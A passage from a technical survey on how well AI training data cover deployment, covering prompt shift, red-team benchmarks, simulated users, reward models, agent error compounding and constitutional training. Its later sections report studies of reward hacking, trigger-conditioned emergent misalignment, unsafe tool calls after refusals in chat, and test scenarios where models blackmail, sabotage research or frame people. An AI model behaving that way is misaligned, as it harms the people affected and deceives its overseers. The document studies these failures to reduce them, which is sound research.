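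The matched model may also have an advantage because it has trained on other prompts from the same people. The regional examples suggest that a few heavy users dominate some regions. Two of the prompts that best represent Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sport, and two of the Massachusetts examples ask for a "vividly detailed" story. If a few people wrote much of each region's data, the experiment measured differences between individuals more than differences between places. The same could be true of user groups, even low-volume ones, because a person whose internet address changes would count as several users.

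Language probably explains some of the difference between places. WildChat's language labels are imperfect, and one of the examples from Paris is in French although the experiment was limited to English. A model trained on prompts from Michigan might answer that example in the wrong language. But five of the nine regions are American states, and the average MAUVE of 0.05 is so low that most pairs of states must also differ greatly. Language also doesn't obviously explain the losses between user groups.

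Two further tests would settle much of this. The first would keep each user's prompts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The second would run the comparison on random splits, for which Seegmiller and Preum report distances but not losses. If a model lost far more than half of its decided comparisons on random splits, the method would be at fault. A strong preference by GPT-4o for whichever answer came first is unlikely to be the cause, because it would also have affected the time splits.

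The settings are also harsher than most real training. In the user-group splits, a mismatched model was trained on no data from the group it served, whereas a developer would normally train on a mixture of data from all its users. Seegmiller and Preum did not test such mixtures. Their results are good evidence that prompts shift and that matching data help, but the 88% does not estimate how much an ordinary assistant loses when new users arrive.

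### Red-team benchmarks and ordinary traffic

The same measures can compare real traffic with tests. A red-team benchmark is a set of prompts meant to make a model produce harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts). One comparison used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones, and the other used embeddings.

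| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are thus more than three times as similar to each other as to what users typed. A gap is expected, because prompts on any narrow subject resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. A useful baseline would be the similarity of ordinary queries to one another, which may also be low because they cover so many topics. Kaur also reports that the distance between AdvBench and HarmBench, 0.014 to 0.022, is about the same as their distance from user traffic, 0.014 to 0.020.

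Whatever measure of distance is used, a test result applies only to prompts from the same source as the test. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 independent test prompts, Kaur calculates that its true rate of harm on prompts from that source is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If the company tested its assistant on 520 billing questions and found no error, the assistant could still get every money transfer wrong, which would make its error rate in deployment 10%. A limit on the deployment rate requires an additional assumption about how test prompts relate to deployment prompts.

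Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, while designers of red-team benchmarks aim to imitate the deliberate attacks that deployed models also face. A benchmark could therefore be far from ordinary conversation but close to real attacks. Comparing benchmarks with LMSYS-Chat-1M cannot test this, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to use instead. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

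Other tests draw directly on real traffic. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased WildChat queries, partly so that the prompts would be new to the models under test. Its makers then filtered the prompts by quality and subject, so the benchmark contains real requests but not in their original proportions. Developers can preserve those proportions by replaying the start of real conversations to a new model before release.

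### Simulated and real users

A fixed list of first prompts does not show how a conversation continues, so developers increasingly use a second language model to play the user when they train and test assistants over several turns. The simulated user may not behave like real people, which would create another gap in coverage.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 user simulators with real users. Each simulator received summaries of users' goals from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then pursued those goals in conversation with an assistant. A language model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation under six headings, such as how the user makes requests, gives background information and responds to answers. The researchers embedded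 these descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters and compared how the real and simulated descriptions were distributed across the clusters, much as MAUVE does.

The baseline pairs each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The table gives Jensen–Shannon divergences, which again have a maximum of 0.69.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
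| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from real users | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The baseline is about as low as it could be, since two random samples of 5,000 conversations from the same population, sorted into 500 equally common clusters, would differ by about 0.025 by chance alone. The simulators are far above the baseline, and for writing even the best of them is more than halfway to the maximum. UserLM-8b's result for writing may be too favourable because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

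The clusters also show where the simulators differ from real users. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way users reject a solution or ask for an alternative. But it rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that real users send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they mostly leave out. An assistant trained only with such simulated users gets little practice responding to terse commands.

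Using several simulators helps only if they differ. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons between simulators, so many of them share the same gaps. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding divergence to 0.226, slightly better than either model alone. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with gemma-4-31B, a similar simulator, gave a worse result than gemma-4-31B alone.

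Mehri and colleagues also ran a check that is relevant to every distance in this section. When they embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators appeared close to real users. The simulators had received the real users' goals, so their conversations covered the same subjects, which was mostly what the embeddings reflected. A developer who compared only the text would have concluded that coverage was good. LENS computed MAUVE from embeddings of the prompts themselves, which may be another reason MAUVE failed to predict losses across different kinds of split.

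The gap between real and simulated users may partly reflect the assistants they talked to. The real users talked to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a much newer model. People complain and repeat themselves less when the answers are better, and the baseline does not correct for this because both groups of real users had the older assistants. The ranking of the simulators is more reliable than the absolute size of the gap because they all talked to the same assistant. The ranking also hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000.

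### Prompt shift and response shift in reward models

A reward model can encounter unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or both. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines a setting with both changes, in which labellers judge the reference policy's responses to prompts from one distribution, and the reward model then scores the trained policy's responses to prompts from another. Experiments that change only the prompts or only the responses can show which change matters more.

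In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model that judges summaries. They translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the responses (the summaries) or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and measured how often the model picked the summary that people preferred. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

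| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts, and it made the model overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced words in the prompts at random, and accuracy fell surprisingly little even when none of the original text remained. The model must have been scoring the summaries largely on their own, for instance by how well they read. That would explain the smaller effect of translating the prompts without implying that prompt coverage matters little. A reward model that ignores the prompt is unaffected by a shift in prompts, but it also cannot detect whether an answer fits the question.

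LeVine and colleagues also tried to use the reward model's scores to detect unfamiliar input. Given a random pair of one shifted and one unshifted example, their method rated the shifted one as more unusual 63% of the time when prompts were translated and 73% when responses were translated. Guessing would give 50%. The method is too weak to identify individual requests that the training data fail to cover.

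The effect of a shift also depends on how the model computes its score. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs a number. DPO instead produces an implicit reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models on UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs. The table shows how often each kind ranked two responses correctly.

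| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same prompts, responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Changing the subject lowered the explicit models' accuracy more than changing the wording did, so the finding that responses matter more than prompts does not hold for every kind of shift. The implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code than on prompts from their own dataset. Both kinds of model had the same training data, so any coverage measure computed from that data would give them the same score on each test. Yet their accuracy differed by 6 to 11 points, and neither kind was more accurate on every test.

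Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit models to their dependence on specific tokens. Raising the probability of one good answer can lower the probability of another answer with the same meaning but different words. In a simple test with statements to agree or disagree with, implicit models ranked the original responses perfectly but got only about 2% right after the researchers reworded them. Explicit models still got them all right. Neither kind handled a large change of subject well. After training on mathematics alone, both were right only 51% to 52% of the time on chat and code, close to guessing.

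These differences carry over to the language models trained with the rewards. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Gemma-2B in several rounds on prompts that differed from those used for the reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with an implicit one.

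### Public preference sets and real conversations

The makers of public preference datasets usually state where their prompts came from, which gives a first idea of how well the prompts represent real use. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), UltraFeedback's prompts, about 60,000 in total, come from public datasets such as FLAN (a collection of language tasks) and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions). Lin and colleagues also list ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The preference data for Tulu 3, a family of open models, contain 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat. HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, consists of conversations between people and a model, with human judgements of the answers.

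A list of a dataset's sources is not enough to calculate density ratios. Tulu 3's data include real requests, but the developers chose what share of the mixture they make up, so that share doesn't show how often users make such requests. These datasets and WildChat are public, so anyone can apply the measures described above to them.

Accuracy on real conversations tests more directly whether a preference set is useful for them. Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on three sets and tested each model on several. One of the sets, from Chatbot Arena, contains questions and votes from real visitors in spring 2023. The table gives the results for Gemma-2B.

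| Training set | Arena | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 66.2% | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 77.7% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 55.2% |

A model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena conversations as one trained on other Arena conversations, even though most of UltraFeedback's prompts come from curated datasets and GPT-4 provided the judgements. UltraFeedback is several times as large as the Arena set, which may have made up for the mismatch. Size was not enough for HH-RLHF, which has about five times as many pairs as the Arena set, but produced a model about seven points less accurate on Arena conversations.

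These accuracies do not show whether HH-RLHF's prompts are the problem, because the sets also differ in their responses and labellers. HH-RLHF's responses came from older models, and its labellers judged harmfulness as well, so they may have preferred different answers from Arena visitors. That would also help to explain why the models trained on the other two sets did badly on HH-RLHF.

A developer with its own traffic can make a cleaner comparison by sorting training prompts and user requests into the same topics and calculating each topic's share of both. It could publish the two lists of percentages without revealing any conversation, although it would need to be careful with small topics, which might identify individual users. Ouyang and colleagues published something similar for InstructGPT when they reported the kinds of task in customers' prompts. With both lists, outsiders could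 calculate density ratios like those for the company, at least for the topics the developer chose.

Developers can also obtain preference data from real traffic. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions during real conversations instead of annotators' comparisons. These models matched or outperformed conventional reward models on standard benchmarks. Training on real conversations removes most of the difference between training prompts and current traffic, but it covers only requests where the user reacts to the quality of the answer. For example, a customer whose payment goes through twice may thank the assistant and notice the mistake only days later.

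## Coverage of the action sequences of agents

An agent can reach states its training data doesn't cover even when the user's request is familiar, as in the earlier example of the payment that timed out. Its state includes its tools, its files, and every earlier action and result, so the number of possible states grows quickly. If each turn offers five plausible actions with two possible results each, one request can lead to ten billion possible histories after ten turns.

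The agent's own choices partly determine which of these histories occurs. If the assistant overwrites the file of payment records at step 5, it has to continue without that file at step 6, and demonstrators who kept the file never showed how to do that. An agent can also lose information during a long run. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-running agents, warns that software that condenses an agent's history to save space may drop safety instructions that have not come up since the start.

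### How small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, as supervised fine-tuning on agent trajectories does. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses can grow with the square of the trajectory's length. Let ε be the learner's error rate in states that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. After its first error, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration contains, where ε says nothing about its behaviour. In the worst case, it makes an error at every remaining step. A first error at step 1 then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

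ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that there are problems in which the cost really does grow this way.

Suppose the assistant makes an error, meaning it departs from the demonstrated action, at 0.1% of steps. In a run of 200 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. If each error affects only its own step, a run averages 0.2 wrong steps. If the first error makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 19. Doubling the length to 400 steps then raises the average to about 71, nearly four times as many.

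The actual cost lies between these extremes and depends on whether the agent can recover. Ross and colleagues let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. Searching the wrong folder wastes only a step or two, so u is small, but sending money to the wrong account may be impossible to undo, so u can be large.

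A constant error rate is also a simplification. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. This pattern is closer to the worst case above than to independent errors at a constant rate.

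### When demonstrations are enough

Growth with the square of the length is avoidable under some conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss grows at most linearly if:

- training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions;
- the set of candidate policies includes the expert's;
- the policy uses the same parameters at every step;
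- the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model meets the first and third conditions. With all four, the loss is at most proportional to

R · ln|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the number of steps and the growth is linear. If only final success counts, R is 1 and the length drops out.

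This is because each demonstration tests a whole run. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 2% of runs. Its chance of matching all of 1,000 demonstrations is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion, whether a run has 20 steps or 200, so training will almost certainly reject it. A policy with a given error rate per step can still do as badly as Ross and Bagnell showed, but 1,000 demonstrations will usually produce a lower error rate than their analysis assumed.

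The other two conditions often fail for language agents. Human demonstrators vary in their actions, as do models that sample theirs. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth with length is unavoidable in general when rewards add up over the steps, although growth is linear again if the agent can recover from mistakes. The candidates also exclude the expert if, for example, the company's payments staff can see a screen that the assistant cannot. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not increase with length. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. The theorem also assumes that the learner faces the same kinds of task as the expert, so it does not cover transfers if the demonstrations contain none.

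### Ratios along a trajectory

The density ratios of an agent's actions multiply along a trajectory, like those of the tokens in a response. The probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel if the tools behave the same way in training and deployment. If the trained agent is 5% more likely than the source of the data to take each of 200 actions, the ratio for the whole trajectory is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. For 400 actions, it is about 300 million.

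*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the variance of this product in an example. The last column gives the effective sample size from the earlier formula.

| Steps | Variance of the ratio | What 100,000 recorded runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | about 26,000 runs |
| 16 | 256 | about 390 runs |
| 32 | 73,000 | about 1 run |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | practically nothing |

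Estimating the variance from data can hide its exponential growth. When the survey estimated it from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, because the runs with the largest ratios were too rare to appear. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that this growth occurs even when the overlap at each step is only slightly thin.

Comparing how often two policies visit each state, rather than comparing whole trajectories, can keep the probability ratio from growing with trajectory length. In an example from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), an agent moves left or right around a circle. One policy moves left more often and the other moves right more often, so the ratio of a long trajectory's probabilities under the two policies can be enormous. But in the long run both policies visit every position equally often, so the ratio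 of their visit frequencies is 1 at every position.

This works because different routes lead to the same position. If a language agent's state is its entire history, two different histories never lead to the same state, and the occupancy ratio is as extreme as the product. A developer could instead use a shorter description of the state, such as the current files and the status of each payment. The resulting ratio is meaningful only if nothing else in the history affects what the agent should do next.

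### Training on the agent's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for covering the states a learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on all of it, and return to step 2.

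After enough rounds, the method finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest error rate that any candidate policy achieves on all the collected states. This bound grows linearly with sequence length if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the expert cannot, as after an irreversible payment, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

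Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted the method to software agents. Two small Qwen3 student models learned from a larger teacher on 2,338 programming tasks. In each run, the student and teacher each took some of the turns, and the teacher's share fell over time. At every state, the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken. The table shows the share of 466 tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

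| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the smaller model, the lead over plain imitation is about 20 tasks. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of that lead, but the lead is even bigger for the larger model.

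The researchers also measured the smaller student's KL divergence from the teacher in states the student itself reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10. The rise suggests the teacher's runs no longer covered the states the student was reaching. This check requires access to the teacher's probabilities, but it doesn't require a list of possible situations.

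Step-by-step labels can be wrong, however. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that many actions prove right or wrong only later, and that teachers make mistakes too. Its method, SCoRe, examines the complete run before correcting an error, then lets the student continue. Coverage of the student's states also goes out of date. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts each run and an expert finishes it, but the paper acknowledges that the student's portions become less representative as training changes the student.

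### Good behaviour in chat and with tools

An agent can be competent with its tools and still use them for something it should refuse. Claude 4's harmlessness training contained almost no tool use, so it matters whether good behaviour in chat carries over to actions.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools available. Twenty automatic rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as a transfer without the required approval.

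| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It made calls for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) helped but did not close the gap. For Llama, the rate was 11% with the reminders and 37% with a neutral prompt.

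The requests with tools also named specific tools, so their wording differed from the chat version. Without a comparison between two chat wordings, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a more direct mismatch, in which all six models they tested sometimes refused in words while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even with safety-focused system prompts.

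Harmful training data can leave a similar split between contexts. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user, for example, may also give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether later training on harmless chat repairs this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless chat examples. Across three training runs, they asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each, with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

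After 10,000 chat examples, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero in the standard test and 0.41% with the coding prompt. The second rate is about ten times the first, but it is only around ten answers in 2,400. The repair also largely worked with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on code-like prompts for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code.

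Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training left much more misbehaviour. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who does not know about the recipes has little reason to try that prompt, so standard tests can miss the behaviour even when they contain many questions.

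MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found the same division between chat and agentic tasks in a more realistic training process. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, they studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They then applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. For example, if a model had misbehaved in 20% of agentic runs before the safety training, it would still do so in up to 14% afterward.

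In the same account, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. This technique adds a statement to the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that the model does not learn it as a general trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training prompt can itself become a trigger for misalignment. GPT-4.1 was trained with such a prompt on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. It then gave no misaligned answers under an ordinary or an opposite prompt, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the training prompt. When the training data came from another model, the figure was 21.6%.

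### Diversity of tools, environments and routes

Developers can measure the diversity of agent data even when they cannot calculate density ratios. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), they often count tool categories and combinations of tools, or filter out tasks that resemble one another. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several such counts to compare two training sets of 48,000 trajectories generated by the same teacher model. One set contains web research tasks and the other uses tools from several fields.

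| Measure | Web research | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Different tools | 2 | 373 |
| Different sets of available tools | 1 | 46,398 |
| Different sequences of tool calls | 1,231 | 25,084 |
| Average test score after fine-tuning | 22.5 | 32.2 |

In one comparison, training on 12,000 trajectories with tools from four domains produced better results on unseen benchmarks than training on 48,000 web research trajectories. Adding tools from new fields kept improving the results, whereas recombining the same finance tools gave limited gains that soon levelled off.

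These experiments do not fully separate the effect of diversity from that of similarity to the tests, so part of the benefit may come from covering the tests' subjects. DIVE's tools cover finance and medicine, and so do several of the benchmarks. With reinforcement learning added, the model's success rate rose from 2% to 34% on a finance benchmark, but only from 10.8% to 18.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, a field that was not one of DIVE's expert fields.

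Diversity can have diminishing returns. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models in 50, 75 and 85 environments and tested them on unseen tasks with several turns of tool use. The results improved with more environments, but the gains flattened between 75 and 85, perhaps because the later environments had similar tools and tasks.

An agent's situation also includes its harness, the program that passes tool calls and results between the model and its environment. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) varied only the harness and kept the tasks and training recipe the same.

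| Harnesses in training | Success in ZeroClaw | Success in OpenClaw | Success in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in one harness helped only a little in the other two. A coverage measure based only on tasks would not show this gap, because the tasks were identical. Most of the improvement from training in all three harnesses comes from direct practice in each, but the extra 2.5 points in ZeroClaw suggest that variety also helps.

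Varied solutions to the same kinds of problem also matter. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned one model on similar solutions and another on diverse solutions from the same pool, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On problem families absent from the fine-tuning data, the model trained on diverse solutions solved more problems at least once in eight attempts, by 16.9 percentage points. Those families did appear in the reinforcement learning, so the result reflects how well the model learned from that stage, not its performance on entirely new problems.

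When a model generates its own runs, even a few prompts can lead to many states. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) found that training on a single prompt reached 71.5% of the full dataset's state coverage, while training on 16 distinct prompts reached 98.9% and matched the accuracy of full-data training. These percentages are relative to the full dataset, so they do not measure how much of deployment the full dataset covers.

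Estimates of unseen states have the same limitation. *StateCraft* (2026), which trains a model to simulate a computer interface, counted 5,615 distinct states in its recorded trajectories. It estimated a total of about 6,362 states, or 88% coverage, using Chao1, a relative of the Good–Turing estimate that extrapolates from the numbers of states seen once and twice. But in 60 sessions with simulated file systems, the recorded actions reached only 9.6% of folders on average, and about 1% of folders seven levels deep.

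More training can even reduce performance in environments it leaves out. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning in one of four text environments (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. For models first fine-tuned on example runs, success rates fell in all twelve combinations of training and test environment. The similarity between environments predicted the size of the drop poorly. Household and laboratory tasks both involve handling objects, but success in the laboratory fell from 18% to 10% after household training and only to 13% after Sokoban training.

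Liu and colleagues suggest that training in environments with more information in each state and longer plans preserves other skills better. They regard the pattern as indicative because they had only four environments. They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to the states in half of the training runs. Average success in the other environments rose by 6% to 43% in relative terms, although the change added no new tasks or tools.

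The initial fine-tuning, which used runs from every environment except Sokoban, had mixed effects. When reinforcement learning on Sokoban followed, success in the online shop fell by 11%, compared with 56% for a model without that fine-tuning. But when reinforcement learning in the online shop followed, success on Sokoban fell by 36%, whereas without the fine-tuning it had risen by 2%. Sokoban was the only environment left out, so the result may not hold for others, but it raises the possibility that adding data for some environments makes a model worse in those that remain uncovered.

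## Constitutional data and the attempt to cover principles

Nobody can write a training example for every situation a model will face. With constitutional data, the developer instead trains the model on principles and the reasons for them, hoping the model will apply them in situations the data do not contain. If this works, the developer has to cover a few hundred principles rather than billions of situations.

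### Clause coverage and situation coverage

Clause coverage is the share of a constitution's clauses that some minimum number of training examples depend on. Situation coverage is the share of deployment situations, weighted by how often they occur, in which the clauses settle what the model should do, meaning that careful readers of the text would accept the same responses.

Suppose the company in the running example gives its assistant three clauses: carry out the customer's instructions, protect the customer from harm, and tell the truth. It writes 1,000 training examples for each clause, so clause coverage is 100%, but all the examples are easy. The table shows how far these clauses determine the right response to customers' requests, as percentages of all requests.

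| Kind of request | Share | Clauses settle | Clauses leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 25%, such as what a charge is for | 25%, such as whether to mention a cheaper plan unasked |
| Writing | 25% | 15%, such as a thank-you letter | 10%, such as a complaint that hides the customer's own mistake |
| Medical | 15% | 3%, such as what to do about chest pain | 12%, such as how to take more than the usual dose |
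| Money transfers | 10% | 2%, such as a regular payment | 8%, such as a large payment to a new account |

Situation coverage is only 45%. No clause clearly applies to the cheaper plan, and in the other open cases two clauses conflict. The company could add a fourth clause that gives protection from harm priority over instructions. If that settled all the medical and transfer cases, situation coverage would rise to 65%. Clause coverage would fall to 75% until the company wrote examples for the new clause.

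Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for preference data in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Given two responses to a prompt, there is consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. There is conflict if principles favour different responses, and indifference if none favours either. They applied 21 principles to two public sets of safety data, with GPT-4o judging which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. The rest showed either consensus or indifference, so the principles settled at most 80% to 85% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles may reduce indifference but will probably create more conflict.

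*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a longer list of principles cannot close this gap completely. Someone still has to decide which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read each principle and which one should give way. A rule for making these decisions would itself need interpretation. This is one reason to train a model on explanations as well as rules, since a reader who knows the purpose of a rule has more guidance when its wording does not settle a case.

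### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* began as an investigation of the blackmail described earlier. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Safety data with almost no tool use had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents.

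A gap in the data does not by itself explain why a model would choose blackmail. The hypothesis mentioned earlier is that a model falls back on its pretraining where safety training is thin. On this account, Claude treated the test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some independent support, citing evidence of "alignment elasticity", a tendency of language models to resist further training and return to behaviour from pretraining.

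Kutasov and colleagues give two main arguments for the hypothesis, besides the effect of changing the AI's name. First, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour even when all the later training stayed the same. Second, misbehaviour did not increase during further reinforcement learning, as it should have if that training were the cause. The second argument is weaker because the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about side effects of training for other abilities, such as coding.

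### Correct actions and good reasons

The table adds several variants to the training experiments described earlier. The rate of misaligned behaviour is an average over three tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
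| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | not reported | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | not reported | 19% |

The assistant avoids the unethical option in every near-copy, whether or not its reasoning was improved. To improve the reasoning, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction when it generated the answers. The best instruction was to be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it. These answers discussed the assistant's values more often, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply ignored the chance to misbehave.

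The researchers also tried selecting near-copies with the reward model from Claude's regular training, and the result was worse than 15%. They believe this reward model, like Claude, was poor at evaluating behaviour in such scenarios. If so, the same gap in coverage affected both Claude and the reward model that could have corrected it.

The advice data look very different from the tests. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why operators and regulators should be involved, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

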